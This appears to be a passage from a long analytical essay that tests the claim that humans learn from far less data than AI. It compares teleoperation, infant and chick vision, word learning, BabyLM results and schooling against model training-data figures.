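Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses robots as another example of the human advantage. It says that a person can learn to operate any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely "within hours". AI systems have had millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't use the same machines for complex, open-ended work. The essay gives no source for "within hours", but the claim is plausible for a well-designed interface.

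A small test supports the idea that adults can learn a new movement quickly. In 2024, Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn described Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms. The operator moves a second pair of arms by hand, and the robot's arms copy them. Eight people used the robot to try two household tasks. After five attempts at each, which took only minutes, they worked almost as fast as an expert operator.

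Such an interface lets people use almost everything they already know about reaching and grasping, because the gripper moves left when the operator's hand moves left. The learner has to get used to the robot's size, its delays and the missing sense of touch, but the basic relation between movement and effect stays the same. An interface with a separate joystick or button for each joint would be more like the two-handed cursor, which people took about four days to control almost normally. The word "any" in "any robot arm" is therefore too strong, unless "operate" means slow and careful use. The people who tried to follow a fast target with a mirrored cursor were still failing at the end of a whole session.

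Robot models that learn from demonstrations now need much less new data per task than Patel's total suggests, because they too start with broad training. In late 2024, the company Physical Intelligence described π0 (pi-zero), a model it had pretrained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. The simplest new tasks took about 5 more hours of demonstrations, and the hardest took 100 or more. In June 2025, Google DeepMind said a version of its Gemini Robotics model could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. If each lasts 30 seconds, that is 25 to 50 minutes of data.

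These are measures of marginal sample efficiency, and for simple tasks they are similar to the hours that Patel allows a person. For the hardest tasks the robot needs far more. But the person already knows how to fold a shirt or wipe a table and has to learn to use new arms, while the robot model is usually learning a new task with arms it already controls. Five attempts with a remote-controlled robot show how well human skill transfers to a new body, but they are weak evidence of how many attempts a person would need to learn a manipulation that nothing in daily life had prepared them for.

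Robots also exceed people in total training data by far less than language models do. One million hours of demonstrations is about ten times the number of hours a person has been awake by age 18, and several million would be a few dozen times as many.

A robot may learn less from an hour of data than a child does from an hour of experience, though. The demonstrations come from many different machines and often lack any record of touch. They also mostly show what skilled operators did, so a model that learns by copying them rarely gets data on the results of its own mistakes. A child handles objects with one body, chooses what to try next and feels the result. These differences could explain part of the gap even if the learning algorithms were the same, but nobody has measured how much.

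A fairer test of Patel's claim would be to give a pretrained robot model an arm it had never controlled and have it do tasks it had already mastered on other arms, as the human operator does. If the model needed only a few minutes of practice, most of the apparent human advantage in this case would have come from comparing a person adapting to a new body with a model learning a new task.

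## Recognising an object from few examples

A toddler who has met one or two dogs can often recognise others. ImageNet, a standard set of training pictures for neural networks, has about 1,300 labelled photographs for each of its 1,000 categories. This comparison counts only the dogs that someone named for the child, and leaves out how many views of each dog the child had. It also leaves out the months or years the child spent looking at everything else, so a toddler who learns the word "dog" already knows how to see.

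### Many views of a few things

The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of everything her one-year-old son saw that the family called a duck. Three objects dominated the diary: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found the same pattern in head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They took one frame every five seconds and identified each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. On average, the most frequently seen object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the top three accounted for 78%.

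The infants saw few cups but had many views of each. The sampled frames contained 20,339 sightings, or about 180 per infant for each category, from little more than an hour of video per infant. Infants encounter food or dishes about five times a day, so they may collect that many views of cups daily. The same cup may be upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher, so two images of it can differ more than images of two different cups.

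To test whether such lopsided experience is a handicap, the researchers trained three kinds of small network from scratch on 1,500 photographs of animal faces or 3,600 images of objects. In one version of each set, a few individuals appeared far more often than the rest, and in the other all appeared about equally often. All the networks recognised new individuals slightly better after training on the lopsided version. Every training image came with a correct label, which no infant gets, but the result suggests that knowing only three ducks is not much of an obstacle if the child has seen them from many angles.

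Cups are an easy case because every home has them. A child without a dog at home may have seen dogs for only a few minutes, and must then rely more on what it has learned from other animals and objects.

### What children have seen by the age of five

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* estimates how much general visual experience children have. The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They showed each picture for 0.3 seconds and asked which of 16 kinds of thing it contained. They distorted many of the pictures, for example by turning up to 35% of the pixels black or white.

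Children aged four to six made more mistakes than adults, mostly in certain categories. For example, they recognised 36% of clocks in undamaged images, compared with 97% for adults. But damaging the images lowered children's scores by nearly the same proportion as adults'. Children also coped with damage better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Only networks trained on 14 million images or more came close to adults or beat them.

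By the age of five, a child has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has made about 254 million fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in a scene. Many of these show almost the same thing as the one before. If a new image arrives every one to eight seconds, the child has seen 10.6 million to 84.8 million images. The training set of 14 million images falls within that range, while the sets of 940 million and 3.6 billion are more than 11 and 42 times the top of it.

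The size of the children's advantage therefore depends on which network they are compared with. The network trained on 14 million images went through them 30 times, for a total of 420 million showings. This is about five times the child's highest total, a much smaller gap than that between two dogs and 1,300 photographs. The child's advantage in labels is far larger, since nobody names millions of objects for a five-year-old.

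Children and networks with equal scores can also recognise objects in different ways. When a picture combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the youngest children chose the shape in 88% of the answers that matched either cue, while the networks did so in 8% to 57%. The preference for shape could come from the genome, from handling objects or from the kind of images children see, and a study that starts at age four can't distinguish between these causes.

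### Training a network on a child's video

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by training a network on what a child actually sees. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that networks learning without labels would typically need a million to a billion years of natural visual experience to match people on ImageNet. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) lowered the estimate to 20,000 hours, if the network and the image resolution grew along with the data. The paper converts this to 2.3 years by counting 24 hours a day, but at 12 waking hours a day it is about four and a half years, close to the age of the youngest children in the picture tests.

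Both figures are extrapolations, and the second comes from training on no more than 5,000 hours. The estimate fell by a factor of more than 100,000 in two years, which shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, measured what networks can learn from a smaller amount of video. They trained networks without labels on head-camera recordings from three children, with 137 to 194 hours from each. They then froze the networks and used labelled examples to test how useful the learned features were for nine tasks, such as naming objects and places. The networks scored 65–70% as well as one trained on all of ImageNet, and about as well as one trained on a tenth of it. An untrained network scored 19%.

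Together, these recordings amount to about 40 days of waking life. A real child has roughly 100 times as much. The networks had one clear weakness, in that they relied too much on backgrounds and too little on the objects in front of them. Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would fix this or whether a learner needs some built-in notion of an object. They later used some of the recordings, with two colleagues, to teach a network words.

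A newer method gets much closer to that notion without labels. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. The network is given the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame, and it predicts the rest. To do this well, it has to represent what the things in the scene look like and how they are moving. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of the image, check which other parts the network predicts will move with it, and group those parts as one object.

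Trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, the network found objects about as well as several systems trained on large sets of hand-labelled images. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, and nearly perfect on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did almost as well on most tasks, even when it went through the video only once, in order of the child's age.

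The learning method mattered as well as the data. A different video-prediction network did well on the physical tests after training on its usual large collection, but not after training on the children's video. Aw and colleagues treat the network's design, its learning rule and the procedures for getting answers from it as the innate part of their model, and all its information about the world as learned. So a modest inherited prior could be enough for a child to see objects, depth and motion after a few months of looking. The model doesn't learn categories, so it can find a dog but can't recognise two dogs as the same kind of thing.

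### Chicks that have seen one object

Every child in these recordings had inherited a visual system and already had experience using it. Chicks allow a cleaner test because researchers can control everything they see from hatching. In an experiment by Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week alone in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed that object from various angles and another showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks stay close to an object they have imprinted on, and these chicks recognised theirs across 11 new ranges of viewpoint. They did so even when the unfamiliar object was more similar, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen than the new view of their own object was.

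Seeing a single object can still provide a lot of data. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) estimate that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, assuming it sees ten images a second and sleeps half the time. They rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, moved a virtual camera through them as a chick might move, and trained networks from scratch on 10,000 of the resulting images. Networks trained with five learning methods scored between 69% and 83% at telling the two objects apart from new angles, where guessing would give 50%.

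The experiment also shows how built-in structure and learning can substitute for each other. The networks were convolutional, so they had the same small built-in prior about visual patterns as Dubey and colleagues' game-playing agent, and deeper networks have more of this structure. A 10-layer network scored 60% before any training and 89% after training with the best method. A 34-layer network scored 76% before training, and the same method added only four points. Researchers who saw only the final scores couldn't tell how much of each score came from experience.

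Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, ran the test with networks that have no built-in spatial structure of this kind. After 80,000 images, or a few hours of a chick's life, networks of every size did at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest scored lower than the others.

Unlike the chicks, the networks had help from labels, because the researchers scored them by training a final classifier on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 ranges of viewpoint. Scores stayed above chance when the classifier was trained on only one range. In a version without labels, four of five networks reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one, which is a rough equivalent of recognising it. This is good evidence that a chick could learn to recognise an object from its own experience with little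 inherited knowledge of objects, though it doesn't show that chicks lack such knowledge.

Chicks need the right experience to recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised solid objects but not line drawings of them. They also fail to form a stable idea of an object that moves too fast or jerkily. The inherited part may therefore be an expectation that things move slowly and smoothly, much as rats expect sickness to come from food.

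### People who gain sight late

Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, treats children in India who have been blind since birth, many of them with cataracts, and studies how they learn to see. In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of surgery. Each patient examined a shape made from toy-like blocks and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the shape and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to chance. Some patients whom the team retested days or weeks later did far better, with no special training.

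These patients had years of experience with objects and could already talk about them. They could not tell from this what a shape they had felt would look like, but they learned to match shapes they had felt with shapes they saw after very little visual experience. Their knowledge of objects from touch may have made that learning fast, although the experiment had no comparison group without that knowledge.

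Movement seems to matter for people as it does for chicks. In a 2009 study from the same project, newly sighted patients tended to break a still picture into too many pieces but found the objects much more easily when the objects moved. The network in Aw and colleagues' study finds objects in a similar way.

Some visual expectations appear not to need visual experience. In 2015, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues found that two classic line illusions immediately fooled nine newly sighted children aged 8 to 16. All these groups are small, and years of blindness can damage circuits that were working at birth, so failing a test just after surgery is weak evidence that newborns lack an ability. Passing one immediately is stronger evidence that the brain has the ability without practice.

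### Categories in the brain at two months

Rhodri Cusack's group at Trinity College Dublin scanned the brains of more than 100 awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures of 12 kinds of animals and objects. In results published in 2026, the infants' brain activity already differed by category in the part of the visual cortex that adults use to recognise objects. So by the time a child learns the word "dog", its brain has probably been sorting what it sees for a year or so, and mainly has to attach the word to a kind of thing it already distinguishes.

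The scans don't show whether these categories are inherited. A two-month-old has been awake for about 700 hours, assuming the first-year average of 11.5 hours a day. That is five times as long as the single-child video from which Aw and colleagues' network learned to find objects. Newborns see poorly, so this comparison overstates the infant's visual experience, and some of the categories may differ in simple features such as outline. But experience alone could plausibly account for the result. In 2024, Cusack and two colleagues argued that infants' long period of helplessness works like the pretraining of an AI model, letting them learn a great deal about the world before they have to act in it.

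### Counting what the eyes deliver

The amount of visual data a child receives depends heavily on how it is counted. In 2024, Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, which is 57 times the size of a text collection of 10 trillion tokens. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second each and by 16,000 waking hours.

That rate per fibre is probably too high. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or about 10 bits per fibre instead of LeCun's 80. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth. At 12 million bits per second, a 12-year-old who has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds has received the 2.4 × 10^15 bits given in the first section.

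*The data black hole at the center of AI* instead estimates all sensory input between birth and adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. It doesn't explain the conversion, but counting one small image a second gives a similar figure. Many vision networks divide such an image into 196 patches and treat each as a token, so 200 million seconds would give about 39 billion tokens.

| Way of counting | Visual data by age 12 | Text collection of 40 trillion tokens | Child's data compared with the text |
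|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits per nerve fibre per second, text as stored on disk | 3.2 × 10^16 bits | 6.4 × 10^14 bits | 50 times |
| 10 bits per nerve fibre per second, text as stored on disk | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 6.4 × 10^14 bits | 4 times |
| 10 bits per nerve fibre per second, text by its information content | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 15 times |
| One small image per second, 196 tokens each | 3.9 × 10^10 tokens | 4 × 10^13 tokens | One thousandth |

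The last two rows describe the same childhood and the same text. A text token carries about 4 bits of information, while each image patch stands for about 60,000 bits from the retina. Switching from bits to tokens therefore changes the ratio by a factor of about 15,000.

Neither unit measures how much there is to learn. A learner gains little from a signal it could have predicted, and the next moment of vision is mostly predictable from the last. When Aw and colleagues' network had one full frame, adding a tenth of the next frame removed 90% of the error in its prediction of the rest. In the simulated chick chamber, the best method stopped improving at about 20,000 images, or roughly half an hour at ten images a second, so most of a chick's 3 million images probably added little to that skill. The figure of 4 bits per text token already leaves out what can be predicted from the surrounding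 text, but the figure for the retina leaves out only what the eye compresses. The ratio of 15 therefore probably overstates the child's advantage.

Repetition still has some value, as when a child sees many views of the same cup. One sensible measure of the information in a child's experience would be the number of bits that a good predictor could not have guessed, but nobody has calculated this for a whole childhood. It would also depend on the learner, because a newborn can predict much less than a 12-year-old.

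### The argument from blindness

As the first section mentioned, Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea that visual data does for a child what trillions of words do for a language model. If it did, people born blind should be far behind in reasoning and general knowledge, and they are not.

It is less certain how much data blind people miss. Some rough estimates put vision at more than 99% of sensory input, which would leave a blind 12-year-old with about a seventh as many bits as the text collection. Others suggest that hearing, touch and the sense of the body's own movement together supply about as much as vision, which would leave the child with 15 times as many bits as the text. The objection is much stronger if the first estimate is right.

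Deafblind people would be a more severe test, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and a teacher later spent years with her. Many people who are deafblind from birth have other medical conditions, and their development depends heavily on whether someone finds a way to communicate with them by touch. Their achievements show that people can learn without sight and hearing, but often with much more individual teaching than most children get.

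Even at its strongest, the argument concerns general intelligence, not vision. Held's patients had spent years learning about objects by touch and still needed visual experience to recognise them by sight. Years of seeing may be the preparation that matters for recognising a dog at a glance or judging a gap in traffic.

The argument also does not remove the inherited prior, because a child born blind has the same kind of brain as any other child. In people blind from birth, parts of the cortex that normally handle vision respond to touch and language. This suggests that the cortex can learn from whatever input it receives, but that flexibility could come from a powerful learning algorithm, inherited structure that suits many kinds of input, or both.

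## Learning words and a first language

A child who can already tell dogs from other animals only has to attach a name to them, and hearing the name once can be enough to start learning it. In 1978, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett tested this kind of learning with three- and four-year-olds at a nursery school. A teacher asked each child to fetch the "chromium" tray, not the red one. The only other tray was olive green, so the children brought that. When the researchers tested them a week or more later, many had learned something from this one request. Some knew that "chromium" was a colour and some had changed what they called olive, but few knew exactly which colour the word meant.

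Researchers call the first step in learning a word fast mapping, which *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* describes as working out what the word refers to while picking up part of its meaning. In 2008, Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson tested whether two-year-olds remember words learned this way. They showed each child some familiar objects and one new one, and asked for the new one by a made-up name. The children usually chose correctly, but five minutes later they could hardly tell which name went with which object. They remembered more when the experimenter also named the object directly. *Mine, Mine, Mine* reports that three-year-olds who get some help, such as hearing the name repeated, can remember such words up to a week later.

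Young children can easily match a new word to the right object because they already make assumptions about names. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* explains that they expect each object to have only one name. If they see a kangaroo, a koala and an unfamiliar animal, and can already name the first two, they infer that "quokka" means the third. This expectation seems to depend partly on experience. Bilingual toddlers regularly learn two words for the same thing, and *The Role of Audiovisual Speech in Fast-Mapping and Novel Word Retention* notes that they may not use the expectation in the same way as monolingual toddlers.

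Building a vocabulary is much slower. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* reports that children hear an average of 17,000 words a day and, in their first two years, learn about 10 new words every two weeks, or roughly one for every 24,000 they hear. Most of the words children hear are ones they already know or are still learning, so this ratio doesn't measure how much speech they need to learn a single word. But learning "chromium" from one request is still a poor guide to how fast children learn language.

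### Learning that names go with shapes

A child who has just learned "cup" must also decide what else is a cup. The name could extend to things of the same colour, material or shape. From about the age of two, most children choose shape, a tendency researchers call the shape bias. Four-year-olds in the picture tests described in the previous section strongly preferred shape, but those tests couldn't show where the preference came from.

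In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues showed that learning names can produce a shape bias. For seven weeks, they had 17-month-olds play with objects from a few made-up categories while an experimenter named the objects again and again. Objects in the same category had the same shape but differed in other ways. Children this age don't usually have a shape bias yet, but after the training these children extended new names to unfamiliar objects by shape. They also learned object names outside the laboratory much faster than untrained children did. In a second experiment, the benefit depended on both the names and the shape-based categories.

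The trained toddlers had acquired a prior that sped up their learning of words they had not been taught in the laboratory. Varied practice helped adults learn a new cursor rotation in much the same way. The groups of toddlers were small, so the size of the effect on their word learning is uncertain.

Experience can also produce a different bias. *Beyond the Shape of Things* used the same seven-week procedure to teach 17-month-olds that names go with what objects do, and they learned to extend names to objects with the same function. In ordinary life, vocabulary and the shape bias seem to reinforce each other. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew.

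Children can learn words without the shape bias. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism* found it in typically developing children at 20 months, but not in a group of autistic children at any visit, even at 54 months. The autistic children with larger vocabularies showed a stronger bias.

### How many words a child hears

In 2017, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published word counts from day-long recordings of young children's surroundings. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use these counts to estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. A rate of 17,000 words a day is about 6 million a year, near the top of that range. These counts include speech that children only overhear. The amount of speech addressed to children can differ tenfold or more between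 cultures and social groups.

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses a higher figure. It assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million by adulthood. It compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train leading models, and calls the difference "close to a million fold". As a check on this claim, the table gives the ratio for several training sets and several estimates of what a person takes in by 18.

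| Words by age 18 | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million (Patel) | 50,000 times | 200,000 times | 500,000 times | 1 million times |
| 126 million (7 million a year) | 79,000 times | 317,000 times | 794,000 times | 1.6 million times |
| 36 million (2 million a year) | 278,000 times | 1.1 million times | 2.8 million times | 5.6 million times |

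Using Patel's own figure for people, training sets of 10 to 100 trillion tokens give a gap of 50,000 to 500,000 times. A gap of a million times would require 200 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range but five times the 40 trillion used for comparison in earlier sections. The estimates from recordings make the gap larger, but they leave out teenagers' reading. Tokens are also slightly shorter than words on average, which reduces every ratio by about a quarter. In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank put the gap at 10,000 to 100,000 times, close to the low end of the table.

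None of these ratios measures how much text it takes to learn a language, because trillions of tokens also teach a model programming, law, medicine and dozens of languages. Children reach an adult-like command of grammar by about age five, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Bazin and colleagues say a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words, but the recordings suggest 10 to 35 million. A fair comparison would give a model that much language and test only what a five-year-old knows.

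### Training models on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge has come close to this comparison every year since 2023. One of its two main contests limits the training text to 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The other allows 100 million, a generous estimate of what a 12-year-old has heard. The match is only approximate. In 2023, speech directed at children made up 5% of the larger text collection, and film subtitles made up 31%.

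The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model passes if it assigns that one the higher probability. Individual people choose the grammatical sentence about 89% of the time. The 2023 winner scored 80% after training on 10 million words and 85% after 100 million. Meta's Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. The best results in the review by Bazin and colleagues came from the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

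A model can match Llama 2 on this test with about 20,000 times less text, partly by rereading it. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the 2023 winner went through the 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for a total of over 20 billion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would take nearly 3,000 years to hear that many.

The organisers have since limited models to ten passes over the text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that ten leading entries to the 10-million-word contest scored between 67% and 73% on grammar in September 2026, well below GPT-BERT's 81%. Some of this drop may come from changes to the tests, or from entrants now aiming for a high average over nine measures. Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research itself, produced the entry with the highest average.

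### What helped the models and what did not

Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, estimated how much each approach changed a model's average score. Custom-built training texts added about 4.8 points, new training objectives 4.5 and changes to the network's design 3.5. GPT-BERT, a model with a new objective, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words from the text on either side.

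Attempts to build in knowledge of language lowered scores by about 7 points. This is evidence against the particular structures that entrants tried, such as designs that bias a network toward representing sentences as trees, but not against inherited structure in general.

A popular idea was to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried such a curriculum, and most saw no consistent gain. In 2024, using a curriculum was associated with scores about 3.6 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Teams usually ranked text by features that make it hard for people, such as long sentences or rare words, but these may not be what makes text hard for a network.

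Training that adapts to a model's weaknesses has worked better than presenting texts in a fixed order. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model with the best language scores in the 2025 contest on 10 million words trained mainly on the words it predicted least well. A parent who adjusts to what a child already understands does something similar.

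The small models still lack much of what a young child has. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50%, the best score in 2024 was 58.4%. By September 2026, the highest in the 100-million-word contest was 59.5%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). The models also do badly on the constructions linguists consider most revealing. Bazin and colleagues report that the models hardly beat chance at forming questions, regardless of which text they trained on or how much, up to 100 million words.

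The models also fail to pick up new tasks from a few examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues couldn't test their small models this way and had to keep giving them extra training for each task. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism behind in-context learning develops only after a network has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A two-year-old has heard at most about 14 million words and can already guess what "quokka" means from one sentence. In-context learning, which lets large pretrained models learn quickly, therefore seems to need at least 100 times more language than a toddler has heard.

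### Learning words from one child's video

Children learn from more than text. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child, recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and contained about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

The network converted each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and learned to make the lists similar for frames and words from the same moment and different for those from different moments. The training data had no labels showing which object a word named. When the researchers gave the network one of 22 words and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored about 67%. The small network also recognised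 some objects in pictures unlike anything in the child's home.

A follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025), used automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings could learn words, though what they learned varied from child to child.

*Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that moments when someone names an object while the infant is looking at it are fairly rare, compared with how often pictures match their captions in the data used to train AI systems. Vong's network still learned from this kind of input, so a child may not need an inherited, language-specific rule to connect common nouns with things. But the network had many chances to learn each word and received the speech already divided into words. It also learned no grammar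 and didn't infer new names the way a two-year-old does.

### What could explain the child's advantage

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children must inherit some of the structure of language, because what they hear fits many different grammars and they still settle on the right one. The standard example is forming questions. A child can turn "the dog is hungry" into "is the dog hungry?" by moving either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause to the front. Only the second rule works for "the dog that is barking is hungry". The first produces "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this mistake, even though sentences that distinguish the two rules are uncommon in speech addressed to them.

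The small models provide some support for this argument, since they are especially weak at questions. Bazin and colleagues also report that networks trained on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children did not learn the main-clause rule. But they conclude that the results neither confirm nor refute Chomsky, because a network could fail due to its design, because it has no world to talk about, or because it has no reason to ask a question. Much larger models form such questions correctly without any built-in grammar, so inherited rules aren't necessary when text is unlimited, though they could still be necessary at 10 to 35 million words.

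Better general-purpose learning can replace some of that inherited structure. One test checks whether a network tends to use rules about grammar, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, rather than surface rules, such as whether it contains the word "the". Earlier networks needed more than a billion words before they tended to use the grammatical rules. The 2023 BabyLM winner did so after 100 million, although it was trained on them hundreds of times.

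A child also sees and handles the things that people talk about. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that pictures help networks learn some aspects of word meaning when text is scarce, but that the advantage disappears as the amount of text increases. A toddler's situation is closer to the low-text case than a large language model's is. But sight can't be essential, since Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty. No entry that combined images and text beat the organisers' baselines in the 2024 or 2025 contests, which probably reflects the difficulty of training such networks more than how children learn.

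Conversation may matter more. A parent names what a child is looking at, repeats it and answers questions. In 2025, BabyLM let small models learn from a larger model's feedback, but none beat the best models trained on text alone, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained models on dialogue and then on feedback, and their best grammar score was 56%, compared with 72% for the baseline. However, a language model that grades a story is a poor substitute for a parent, so these results don't rule out a large effect in children.

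Cross-cultural evidence suggests that speech addressed to children only partly explains how they learn language. The Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in Bolivia, speak to young children very little, and the children still learn the language. Studies of children learning English, however, find that overheard speech helps them little. How much children learn from overheard speech may depend on what they are used to.

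### Children without an early language

An experimenter can't withhold language from a child, but some children have grown up without it. The best-known case is Genie, whose father kept her isolated until California authorities found her in 1970, at the age of 13. She learned many words but never mastered grammar. Years of abuse and neglect could explain her trouble with grammar just as well as the lack of language could.

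Deaf children provide better evidence, because many grow up in loving families without a language they can perceive. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. In 1990, Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. Some had learned it from birth, some from about the age of five and others after 12. All three groups did equally well on basic word order, but the earlier a group had started, the better it did on the more complex structure of verbs.

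Thirty years of practice, several times as long as a child takes to learn a language, didn't make up for a late start. How much language a person learns from a given amount of input depends on age. This suggests that the human learning algorithm changes during childhood, or that early experience shapes the brain in a way later experience can't.

Patel argues that even 200 million words of language are not needed, because deaf people who use only signing and reading take in far fewer and are still fully intelligent. But a deaf child with signing parents can take in sentences all day, much as a hearing child does. Deaf children who get little language often fall behind. For instance, studies have found that they are late to understand that someone else can hold a false belief, while deaf children of signing parents understand this on time.

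Children can also add structure that their input lacks. Deaf children whose families don't sign often invent gestures and combine them in a consistent order. In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s developed a new sign language. In 2004, Ann Senghas and two colleagues compared how older and younger signers described events such as something rolling downhill. The first group of signers, like hearing Nicaraguans when they gesture, mostly showed the rolling and the downward movement at the same time. Those who joined later, as children, tended to use separate signs for each, in sequence. They could not have copied this from the older signers, so it came from the children themselves. This sequencing could reflect inherited expectations about language, or a more general tendency to break complex things into reusable parts.

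An early language also makes later ones easier to learn. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues tested deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language at similar ages, between about 9 and 15. Those who had learned to speak English before becoming deaf did much better than those who were born deaf and had little early language. English is spoken and its grammar is mostly different from that of the sign language, so what carried over must have been more general than words or rules. Early language also helped with learning English. Deaf adults who had signed from early childhood did about as well as hearing people who had learned English as a second language, while deaf adults without an early language did poorly.

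## Learning reading, mathematics and other taught skills

Speech is old enough for evolution to have shaped how children learn it, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, and programming languages date from the middle of the twentieth century. Sutskever relied on this difference when he argued to Patel that humans have a better learning algorithm. He reasoned that an inherited prior could explain reliable skill at something people's ancestors needed for millions of years, but not at mathematics or coding.

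Sutskever's claim is about how people learn these subjects, not how good they are at them. Patel pointed out in the same conversation that models already beat the average person at both. For the argument to work, people must learn the subjects from little data, without much help from older abilities. Other advantages, such as earlier lessons or a good teacher, must not explain the speed either. Sutskever considers only evolution as a rival explanation.

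One of Sutskever's own examples shows why that matters. Two students take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and the other for 100, and both do very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career. When Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered that the student has "it", a quality he remembered in someone he studied with. That could be a better learning algorithm, but a student who arrived knowing more mathematics would look the same.

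### How long school subjects take

School subjects take far longer than learning to drive. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, children receive about 7,600 hours of compulsory lessons by about age 15. Roughly 1,200 of those hours go to mathematics and 1,600 to reading, writing and literature, not counting homework. The mathematics lessons alone take about 20 times as many hours as a British learner driver spends practising.

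People also learn these skills less reliably than Sutskever's argument suggests. In the OECD's 2022 tests, 31% of 15-year-olds fell below the basic level in mathematics, at which a student can compare the lengths of two routes or convert a price into another currency. In 2001, Michael McCracken and colleagues gave simple programming problems to 216 university students who had just taken introductory courses. The students scored about 23 out of 110 on average.

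Even so, students learn from far less data than a machine does. At the 2,000 words an hour that Patel assumes, 1,200 hours of mathematics lessons contain about 2.4 million words. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model for mathematics using 120 billion tokens of mathematical text, or 50,000 times as much. The model could solve many problems that most 15-year-olds can't, but a fairer comparison would probably still show a gap.

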